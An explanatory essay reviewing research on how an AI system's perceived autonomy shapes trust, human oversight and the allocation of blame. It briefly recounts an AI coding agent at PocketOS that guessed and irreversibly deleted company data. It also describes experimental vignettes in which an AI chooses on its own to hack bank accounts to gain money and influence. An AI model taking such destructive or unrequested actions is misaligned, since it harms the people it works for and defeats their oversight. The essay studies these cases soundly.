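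Participants rated autonomous sellers as more self-interested, at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 3.6 for the others. They thought Tim was much more self-interested than Salesbot overall, but autonomy increased the ratings by a similar amount for both (1.0 point for Tim and 0.9 for Salesbot). They also suspected autonomous sellers more of having a hidden agenda. None of this detectably changed what they chose. Price mattered much more, with the odds of buying 2.4 times higher at $5,000, even though the low price also made people most suspicious.

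Lebrun and colleagues suggest that the size of the discount may have hidden any effect of autonomy on the decision. The story's wording could also explain why no effect appeared. It called the autonomous seller "highly competent" and the best in the dealership, and the other seller someone "of limited competence" whose manager watched for mistakes. Autonomy and skill therefore varied together, and their effects on purchases could have cancelled out if they ran in opposite directions. The wording also makes it uncertain how much of the suspicion was due to autonomy, since a seller's skill at selling may itself make buyers wary. On Lee and See's definition, a person's trust in a machine concerns whether it will serve that person's goals, so a very capable machine that works for somebody else may deserve less trust.

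Self-interest also explains the link between autonomy and suspicion less well for the robot than for the man. When Salesbot is analysed alone, the path from autonomy through self-interest to suspicion only just differs from zero, and Lebrun and colleagues' discussion treats it as present only for Tim. People suspected the manager about half a point more when Tim had to clear his prices than when he set them himself, but with Salesbot their suspicion of the manager was almost the same whoever set the price. People who deal with a company's robot may keep the company in mind even when told that the robot acts independently.

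Perceived autonomy can make people think better of a machine's ability but worse of its motives. Most of the evidence for both effects is about attitudes. Researchers also measured choices in the experiments with the secretly controlled robot and the car sale, and found no reliable effect of perceived autonomy on them. However, the robot experiment was too small to rule out an effect, and participants in the car sale weren't spending real money.

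### When a wrong belief leads to a skipped check

Even a large error in someone's beliefs may not affect their supervision, and a fairly small one may affect it a great deal. A simple calculation shows why. A supervisor who wants to keep expected costs down should check an action when

error rate × loss from an error × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking.

In this made-up example, an uncaught error costs $1,000, and a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, each check saves $8 on average (0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000), four times its cost. Now suppose the supervisor hears that the agent works independently, takes this to mean that it is very reliable, and believes its error rate is 0.1%. A check then seems to save only $0.80, so the supervisor skips it and loses $6 on average each time (the $8 it would have saved, minus its $2 cost).

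The break-even error rate is 2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.8), or 0.25%. A supervisor who believes the rate is 0.5% when it is actually 1% still checks every action, so the mistake costs nothing. A mistaken belief causes a loss only when it and the true rate fall on opposite sides of 0.25%. If the true rate were 0.1% and the supervisor believed it was 1%, they would check needlessly, at a net cost of 1.2 per action. If the true rate were 1% and they believed it was 0.1%, they would skip checks that save a net 6 per action. With these numbers, trusting too much costs five times as much as trusting too little, but a smaller loss per error or a more expensive check could reverse that.

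Suspicion changes the same calculation by raising the estimated loss. A supervisor might accept the error rate of 0.1% but worry that an independent agent will do something drastic that nobody asked for, and put the loss at 10,000. The check now seems to be worth 8 again, so the supervisor makes it. Being told that an agent is autonomous could therefore lead one person to stop checking and another to continue, depending on whether they think about how often it fails or how badly.

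People correct these beliefs slowly through experience, especially if they have stopped checking. An agent with an error rate of 1% has about a 60% chance of completing its first 50 actions without a mistake. A supervisor who sees such a run has learned rather little about the agent's reliability, though it may feel like proof. A supervisor who never checks will discover an error only after it causes a loss.

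### Product names

Car buyers have to form similar beliefs, sometimes largely from a product's name. Tesla sold driver-assistance features, which need a person to supervise them, under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused the company of false advertising. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department said the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when those advertisements appeared and still could not.

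Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla initially argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, and that the case violated its right to free speech. These arguments had little to do with what drivers believed. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving state agencies, held a hearing in July 2025 and sided with the department. The ruling described Tesla's choice of names as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

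The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the department accepted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

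Tesla went to court over the finding all the same. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* describes a complaint dated 13 February, in which the company argues that the department never proved its case about consumers. A regulator can decide that a name is misleading by comparing it with what the car does, but that comparison doesn't show how many drivers were misled. The number probably depends on how long they have had the car. Lee and See report that people's general expectations of others matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. If the same is true of cars, a name should influence drivers who are new to the car more than owners who have had to take the wheel back many times.

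In a separate case, California customers sued Tesla over its claims about self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so for lack of proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. People have to see a claim before they can believe it, and almost everyone who buys a product will come across its name, unlike a statement on a website.

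A driver-assistance system's name can cause a crash only if it leads a driver to believe that the car needs less supervision than it does, trust the car too much and stop watching the road. Surveys that ask drivers what "Autopilot" allows them to do can measure the belief but not how they behave at the wheel, because a driver who thinks it is safe to look away may still keep watching out of habit or nerves. To measure how the name affects behaviour, researchers would have to give people the same car with the system under different names and record where they look.

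## Whether people keep control of a system they think can manage alone

A driver who has stopped watching the road still has a steering wheel and brakes, but can't use them to avoid something they haven't seen. An overseer needs the power to change what a system does, but they also need to know what is happening, have time to act and think of the job as theirs.

A belief that the system can manage alone could weaken all four. The most obvious effect is on knowledge, because people who expect no problems check the system less often. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, an editorial from 2026, also lists loss of skill among the risks of autonomous systems. Someone who hasn't done a job by hand for years may notice a fault but not know how to fix it.

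An overseer's power to act depends largely on what other people decided beforehand. A company that expects its agent to cope alone has little reason to build an approval step, so the overseer may have no way to intervene when something goes wrong. The overseer may also run out of time, because someone who has turned to other work must first find out what the system has been doing, and a fast system may finish its task before they catch up.

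People who share a task can feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave it to their co-workers, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, this also happens when the co-worker is an automated system. People who treat a system as the "decider" may also follow its recommendations without scrutiny, according to *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026).

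Sharing a decision with a machine may not reduce people's sense of responsibility any more than sharing it with another person. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money between themselves and someone else. Some players shared the decision with another person and others with a machine, and the two groups felt equally responsible and equally guilty. This doesn't rule out diffusion of responsibility, since both groups might have felt more responsible if they had decided alone.

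### Overseeing a drone with fewer options

Designers sometimes try to help overseers by reducing their power. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until it got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. Six actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

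A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. This left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had one to judge. They then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, and answered similar questions about the system and its developer.

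People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. People with two, four or six options did not differ detectably in how responsible they felt.

The one-option group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine rounds, but the only action they could select was the right one, so they could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. People with two options did no better than people with six, which is more surprising because a random guess between two is right half the time. The simulated AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants would probably have avoided most of those anyway.

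In this experiment, removing bad options made decisions safer only when it removed the choice altogether, and people who had no choice felt less responsible. This is a dilemma for designers, because one reason to have an overseer is so that somebody takes responsibility. It is hard to see what the overseer adds if the machine chooses better alone and the person just presses the one button it has left them.

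A *pseudo-choice* looks like a choice but gives the person no way to bring about a better outcome. The option to reject every action was probably one, because it could not save the drone. Participants rarely used it. Faas and colleagues report 44 cases in 2,800 decisions, although their figures for the four groups add up to 50. They agree with Sterz and colleagues, who argued earlier that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible. They see support for this in their finding that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

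The tenth round suggests a less reassuring interpretation. Nobody could have prevented the crash in that round, yet people with two or more buttons to choose from still felt more responsible for it than people with one. They had some reason to, because their choices had mattered in the previous nine rounds. Even so, a designer could probably make overseers feel responsible by adding buttons that do nothing useful.

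It is unclear whether people with one option shifted responsibility to the AI. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgements of the AI's and its developer's responsibility did not change between groups. Their results support this for the developer but contradict it for the AI. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly across the groups (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), specifically between people with one option and people with six. This difference was much smaller than the difference in people's ratings of their own responsibility (H = 98.87), and the written results don't give its direction. If people with one option held the AI more responsible, they may have passed some of their own responsibility to it, but if they held it less responsible, they assigned less responsibility overall.

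Faas and colleagues also infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, since they held it about as responsible as its developer. But someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" might mean only that the system caused it.

The experiment changed what participants could do, not what they believed about the drone's autonomy. It is therefore good evidence that people who lose the power to choose also stop feeling that the outcome is theirs, but it does not show that people feel this way whenever they think a machine can operate on its own.

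### Measuring the overseer's contribution

If feelings of responsibility are a poor guide to control, researchers can instead use people's behaviour to calculate how much they contribute. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) do this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero.

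Suppose a system makes a recommendation, Y, and a person then takes an action, X. The person's share of causal responsibility is

Resp = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X).

H(X) is how uncertain we are about the person's action before we know the recommendation, and H(X | Y) is how uncertain we are, on average, once we know it. The person's share is 0% if they always follow the recommendation, since no uncertainty remains, and 100% if knowing the recommendation doesn't reduce our uncertainty at all.

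Imagine a program that marks half of an agent's proposed actions as safe and half as risky. An overseer approves 90% of the "safe" actions and rejects 90% of the "risky" ones. They approve half of all the actions, so H(X) is one bit. Once we know how the program marked an action, we can predict their decision with 90% confidence, and

H(X | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The overseer's share is therefore 47%, even though they nearly always agree with the program. If they agreed 99% of the time, their share would be 8%.

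This measures how much influence a person has, not how well they use it. An overseer who ignored the program and tossed a coin would score 100%. The score also doesn't reflect the stakes, so someone who overrules the program once in a thousand actions scores about 1%, even if that decision saves the company. And because the score is an average over many decisions, it can't show who was responsible for a particular accident. Douer and Meyer later developed separate measures for single past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

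The measure is most useful for showing how little a person may contribute while formally in charge. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon system in which an operator makes the final decision about every target. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the system was. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. When it was three times as good, the share was close to zero. A rational operator would follow the system, so a rule that requires a "human in the loop" would give that human little influence.

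The operator's share stayed higher when the operator and the system's designers had very different priorities. For example, an operator who cared far more about avoiding civilian deaths would have reason to overrule even a much more perceptive system. In one such case in the model, the share rose to between 40% and 50%. An overseer who notices nothing the system misses may therefore still contribute by having different values.

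Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared these predictions with what people do. They paired 60 engineering students. In each pair, one student, the user, inspected imaginary factory products and rejected those that seemed defective, judging by the height of a rectangle on a screen. The other student watched. An alert system also classified each product. Each pair tried two alert systems, one about as good as the user and one much better.

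| | Alert system as good as the user | Much better alert system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility for an ideal user | 69% | 12% |
| Share calculated from users' behaviour | 81% | 49% |
| Users' rating of the human's responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the human's responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Users relied more on the better system, but much less than they should have. They overruled it too often, although they knew it was better than they were. So people can keep too much control even when they recognise that a machine is more capable. The setting may have encouraged this, because users had nothing else to do and 40% of the products were defective. Douer and Meyer expect people to become complacent and wait for the alert when faults are rare.

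They conclude that users of a very capable system may correctly feel that they contribute little. Outsiders such as managers may overrate that contribution and hold users responsible for failures when the users were right to trust the system. The ratings support this only in part. Observers distinguished less between the two systems than users did, but they didn't give significantly higher ratings overall. The users' low rating for the better system also fits what an ideal user would have contributed (12%) better than what these users actually contributed (49%).

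Douer, Meyer and a colleague found better evidence about outsiders in a factory control room, where managers considered the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. Such an operator could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a nearby human who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

### How people supervise coding agents

Users of coding agents have more at stake than students judging rectangles, and they choose how closely to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions.

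New users let the AI agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed hundreds of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

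The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interruptions might also rise without any extra vigilance. A user who reviews each action can object by refusing permission, but once approvals are automatic, the user can object only by interrupting. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore be the same objections in a different form. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

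The users who approved each action may also have had little control to lose, because someone who would approve anything has no influence on what the agent does, however often it asks. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or people may have clicked without reading.

Anthropic attributes the move to automatic approval to a "steady accumulation of trust", though it acknowledges that some users may just be changing the default to suit themselves. Some of this trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

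Supervision also varies with the difficulty of the task. Anthropic examined individual tool calls, such as running a command, made by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls and could see each one only in isolation.

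Whether fewer approvals mean less control depends on how fast a mistake does damage and whether anyone can undo the damage. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, a user who is watching can stop it and restore the old version. In that case, being able to interrupt gives the user enough control and is less tedious than approving every edit. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

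Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, about eight of an agent's 1,000 calls will be irreversible. By the checking calculation, those eight are the most likely to be worth a person's review, because the potential loss is large and eight checks take little time. A user who approves all 1,000 may well be less attentive by the time one of the eight comes up.

*Auto-review* describes how Cursor, the company whose tool PocketOS was using, filters requests. Lists of permitted commands and isolated environments cover most actions, and a classifier reviews the rest. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often then find a safer method. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. Users therefore have fewer requests to read, but they now depend on the classifier to pick out the dangerous ones. Cursor's figures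 don't show how often the classifier lets a harmful action through.

Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Asking is valuable when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but the PocketOS agent guessed instead.

None of these figures measures how many mistakes people catch. To find out whether experienced users have kept control, researchers could plant errors in an agent's work and compare how many each group of users notices in time to prevent damage.

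### Control without approving each step

Some philosophers think that a person can control a system without directing or approving what it does. The best-known version of this view is an account of *meaningful human control* that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out its two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons and intentions of the people it serves.
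- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands how it behaves and what their own responsibility for it is.

Tiebosch gives the example of Mark, who has no medical training and tells a diagnostic system to examine a patient. The system does what he intended, so it meets the tracking condition. But Mark has no idea how it reaches a diagnosis, so the tracing condition fails unless somebody else understands the system well enough. If the diagnosis is wrong and the treatment harms the patient, it would be unfair to hold Mark morally responsible just because he was the only human there.

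Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ranking reasons by how close they are to the action. Wanting to lock a door is a proximal reason, and wanting to avoid a burglary is the more distal reason behind it. One rule they suggest is that a system should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. A car that stops its driver from swerving into a lorry would then be under the driver's meaningful control, because the driver wants to arrive alive.

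The PocketOS agent failed the tracking condition because it deleted data the company wanted to keep. It probably failed the tracing condition too, since nobody at the company seems to have realised what the token allowed the agent to do.

On this account, people do not lose control merely by believing that a system can manage alone. They can stop watching it if it reliably acts on their reasons and someone understands it properly. But it is hard to know that a system is reliable. In the drone experiment, the AI's recommendations served the overseer's purpose for nine rounds and failed in the tenth. Anyone who had seen only the first nine would have thought that the system met the tracking condition. Being able to step in still matters when a system seems to track people's reasons well, because they may discover an exception only when it happens.

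People can't rely on their sense of control to notice when they have lost it. Tiebosch reviews experiments in which people felt more in control when a machine helped them perform well, even though they had less direct control. Tiebosch takes this as support for the tracking condition, since people seem to care more about whether their intentions succeed than about who carries them out. But it also means someone overseeing a successful system could feel in control without being able to change anything it does.

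### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so somebody has to judge how autonomous it is.

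This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. EU legislators postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares that list with the four things an overseer needs.

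| What an overseer needs | What Article 14 requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Monitoring every step becomes impractical on complex tasks |
| Power | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system | A pseudo-choice may satisfy the wording |
| Time | Nothing specific in the list | A stop button doesn't help if the harm takes nine seconds |
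| A sense that the task is theirs | Overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | People can know about a bias and still have it |

The drone interface with one selectable action would satisfy a regulator who checked only for an override button, because the overseer can reject the AI's recommendation. But the drone would then crash. The better legal argument against such an interface is the general requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*, which they cannot do if they have no way to prevent a crash.

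Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should give the overseer more power and knowledge, but it can't guarantee that they will influence the outcome. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator with full authority and perfect knowledge of the system's accuracy still contributed very little when the system was much better at the task.

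Some critics think that oversight will get harder as systems improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice when those systems fail. The evidence that trust has this effect is mixed. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, the people most inclined to trust automation detected more of its failures. But even a vigilant overseer gets little practice at spotting failures if a system rarely fails.

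Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer will catch some errors that the first misses, but each may take less care because the other is checking, so it matters that they work separately.

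Article 14's effect will depend on how regulators test for compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the drone interface had a warning sound, a legend explaining its symbols and a way to reject the AI's advice, but an experiment that included the tenth round would show that no overseer could save the drone.

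## How blame is divided between the machine, its user and its developer

No overseer could have saved the drone in the tenth round, but someone who heard about the crash might still blame the overseer, the AI that greyed out the buttons or the company that built it. How autonomous the AI seems affects whom people blame, but the evidence appears mixed. In some experiments people blame an AI far more than the person using it, while in others they hold a human more responsible because an AI was involved.

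### Two models of blame

According to Alicke's *culpable control* model, published in 2000, people blame someone for a harm to the extent that they think that person controlled it. As Carro and Lagnado summarise it, the model divides control into three kinds. Control over the behaviour is greatest when someone acts freely and on purpose. Causal control depends on how much and how directly the act contributed to the harm. Control over the outcome depends on whether the person wanted and foresaw the consequences. Alicke also argued that a harm makes people dislike whoever seems to be behind it, and that they then overestimate how much control that person had.

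An AI that hacks a bank on its user's orders has causal control, because it makes the transfers, but little control over its behaviour, because the order seems to compel it. If the user asked only for money and the AI came up with hacking by itself, it has more control over its behaviour. It also seems to have more control over the outcome, since an AI that chooses to rob a bank presumably knows that the bank will lose money. The opposite happens to the user, who wanted the hack in the first case but never thought of it in the second.

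Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe proposed the *path model* in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). It treats blame as the end of a series of questions that people ask once they notice that something has broken a norm:

1. Did this agent cause it? If not, people don't blame the agent.
2. Did the agent do it intentionally?
3. If so, what were the agent's reasons? A good reason reduces the blame.
4. If not, did the agent have an obligation to prevent it, and the capacity to do so? People blame an agent who had both.

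Autonomy matters in judging whether a machine acted intentionally, since a system that only carries out instructions hardly seems to have intentions of its own. It also matters in judging whether the machine could have prevented harm, because a system that can't depart from an order can't avoid the order's consequences.

A machine's autonomy also changes how people judge the humans involved. If a user tells an AI to steal, people can judge the user by what they intended, but if the AI steals without being told to, people have to ask whether the user should have foreseen the theft and could have stopped it. Developers hardly ever intend harm, so people will nearly always judge them by what they failed to prevent, however autonomous the machine is.

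### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

In 2006 Kim and Hinds found that people gave a robot more of the blame or credit for a task when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour contributed nothing directly to the result (recounted in Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, 2023). In 2021 Furlough and colleagues found that people blamed autonomous robots more than other robots, but less than humans. Comparing an autonomous robot with a non-autonomous one doesn't show which part of autonomy causes the difference.

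In the first of five experiments by Carro and Lagnado, 50 people read that a user had asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI had decided to hack hundreds of bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In explaining their ratings, they mentioned intention and foresight most often (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and the breaking of norms (18%).

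The second experiment used three versions of the story. Participants rated each agent separately, so the scores did not have to add up to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame (user, AI) | Causing the loss (user, AI) | Able to foresee it (user, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 87, 47 | 82, 62 | 81, 52 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50, 74 | 51, 80 | 42, 69 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 49, 73 | 48, 78 | 41, 69 |

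The large change comes when the AI chooses the means. Both models predict this because hacking then becomes the AI's idea instead of Brown's. The AI's foresight score also rises by 17 points, although it breaks into the same bank in the same way. People seem to assume that whoever chose a course of action knew where it would lead.

Some of the change may be due to wording. The story in which Brown orders the hack calls him "a malicious user", while the one in which he asks for money calls him just "a user". The second story also states that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they accept that an AI acted autonomously, but not whether they would have reached that view from a plain list of events.

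When the AI also chose the goal, its blame did not rise further. This fits the path model, because the hacking did the harm, the AI had already intentionally chosen to hack in the previous version, and wanting power is no better an excuse than wanting money. But with just over 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 11 points in the AI's blame, which is still much smaller than the 27-point rise when the AI chose the means.

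Brown's score of 49 in the last version is harder to explain, because he gives the AI no instruction. He only tells it about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI works out that money would increase its own influence. He intended no crime, and it is hard to see how he could have prevented one. Ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Some participants may have read his remarks as a hint, while others may have thought that anyone who talks to an AI must be partly to blame for what it does afterwards.

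### The same act by a human and by an AI

The third experiment swapped the roles of the AI and Brown. The AI told Brown either to hack the bank or to make money, and Brown did the hacking himself. The table shows the blame scores from the second and third experiments side by side.

| Role | Blame if a human has the role | Blame if an AI has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on those orders | 87 | 47 |
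| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the bank, and does it | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for doing the same thing. In the versions with an order to hack, Brown got about 87 points whether he gave the order or carried it out.

Acting on orders reduced the AI hacker's blame by about 26 points but the human hacker's by only 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect humans, more than AIs, to be able to depart from instructions, and so think a human who follows an instruction shares the intention behind it. If that is right, perceived autonomy explains part of the gap in blame between humans and AIs, and the gap should shrink when the AI makes its own choices. In the study, the gap fell from 40 points to 20 when the AI did so.

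Perceived autonomy does not explain the whole gap, because 20 points remain even when the AI is free to choose. The two groups of participants may also have differed. Those in the third experiment were about seven years older on average than those in the second, and people were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. The swapped stories are also strange. The AI wants the money for "its own political campaign", and only one version calls it "rogue".

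### Adding the developer and taking the AI apart

The fourth experiment added a careless company that had developed the AI. In the story where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the story where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown went shopping and left it unsupervised.

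| | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose the hack | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The developer's blame barely depended on what the AI chose for itself, as the path model would predict if people judge developers by what they failed to prevent. In their discussion, Carro and Lagnado call the AI "significantly more blameworthy" in the second story, but in their detailed results the developer's blame rating is much higher than the AI's. These ratings don't show how people would judge a developer who had tested the system carefully, because neither story includes one.

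Participants also thought the hack would probably have happened without Brown. They put the likelihood at 59 out of 100 in the story where he ordered it, compared with 24 when the story had no developer. Yet they gave him 88 for blame. People can evidently blame someone severely for a harm they think would probably have happened anyway, provided the person meant to cause it.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer lowers people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. The evidence for this is weak. In the story where the AI chose to hack, the user, Brown, got a blame rating of 50 without a developer and 36 with one, while the AI got 74 and 68. Only Brown's drop was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the two drops did not differ significantly from each other. In the story where Brown ordered the hack, his blame rating did not drop.

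The comparison is also flawed because the stories in the second experiment mention Brown's plans for a political campaign, and the developer stories don't. The first experiment is a better baseline because its story has no campaign either. Brown scored 45 there, so the fall is only 9 points, which could easily be due to chance. However, the developer stories give people a new reason to blame Brown, since he left the AI unsupervised, and his score still didn't rise.

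The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the user ordered the hack, the split made little difference (93 for the user, 48 for the language model and 50 for the tool). When the AI chose the hack, the tool got 79, the language model 70 and the user only 28. The user's score was 17 points lower than in the first experiment, a drop that chance does not easily explain.

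Carro and Lagnado suggest that when an AI is split into two parts, people spread responsibility over more components and leave less for the human. They also report that the split lowered the AI's causal score from 80 to 69, but 69 is the score of the language model alone, and the average for the two parts is about 74. The parts' average blame score was 75, almost exactly that of the undivided AI. The split therefore reduced the AI's scores little or not at all, while people held the user considerably less responsible.

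This could matter in real disputes, because companies can choose how to describe their systems. At PocketOS, one company made the language model and another made the tool around it. A user who explains this arrangement in detail may be blamed less than one who just says "the AI did it", even though both did the same thing.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Readers of the bank-hacking stories always know who chose to hack, but in workplaces it is often less clear who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines what people think when a team has made a mistake and nobody can tell which member was at fault.

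The 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. One member was a human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. An audit then found wrongdoing by the team, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants moved a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. A score of 50 means an equal split.

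| Study and mistake | Whom participants judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| 2: falsified records | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4: discrimination | Themselves | 56 | 45 |
| 4: discrimination | An employee called Jo | 64 | 55 |

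The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate in every comparison. The severity of the mistake made no detectable difference. People were more lenient towards themselves than towards Jo, but having an AI teammate raised both scores by about the same amount.

Nyilasy and colleagues say participants blamed themselves for no good reason. That fits their third and fourth studies better than their first. In the first, people with an AI teammate gave themselves 48, almost an even split, while people with a human colleague gave themselves 41. Participants may have been unusually ready to blame a human colleague, and less ready to blame the AI. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, where people divided real money, those who shared the decision with a machine felt no more responsible than those who shared it with a person.

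The researchers attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In the second study they also asked which team member could have had more freedom, more independence and more opportunity to decide without consulting anyone. Participants rated the human's autonomy at about 71 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was another human. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12-point effect on responsibility, or a little under half.

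The fourth study tested mind perception as a rival explanation. Participants rated how far the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They saw much less mind in the AI than in the human, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

This is weaker evidence for autonomy over mind than it seems, because no study tested the two against each other. The questions about autonomy used the same kind of slider as those about responsibility, with one teammate at each end. A habit of moving sliders towards the human would therefore have produced a correlation between the answers. The questions about mind concerned only the teammate and used a scale from 1 to 7. They also combined planning with feeling, which could hide an effect of either. None of the studies was preregistered, and all of them concerned bank loans.

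One of the three responsibility questions in the later studies was who should take most of the punishment. Some people want to punish machines, but many participants may have moved the slider for this question towards the human because a bank can discipline an employee but not software. The first study included only a question about who was more responsible, and it found the smallest effect.

### Whether one rule explains both results

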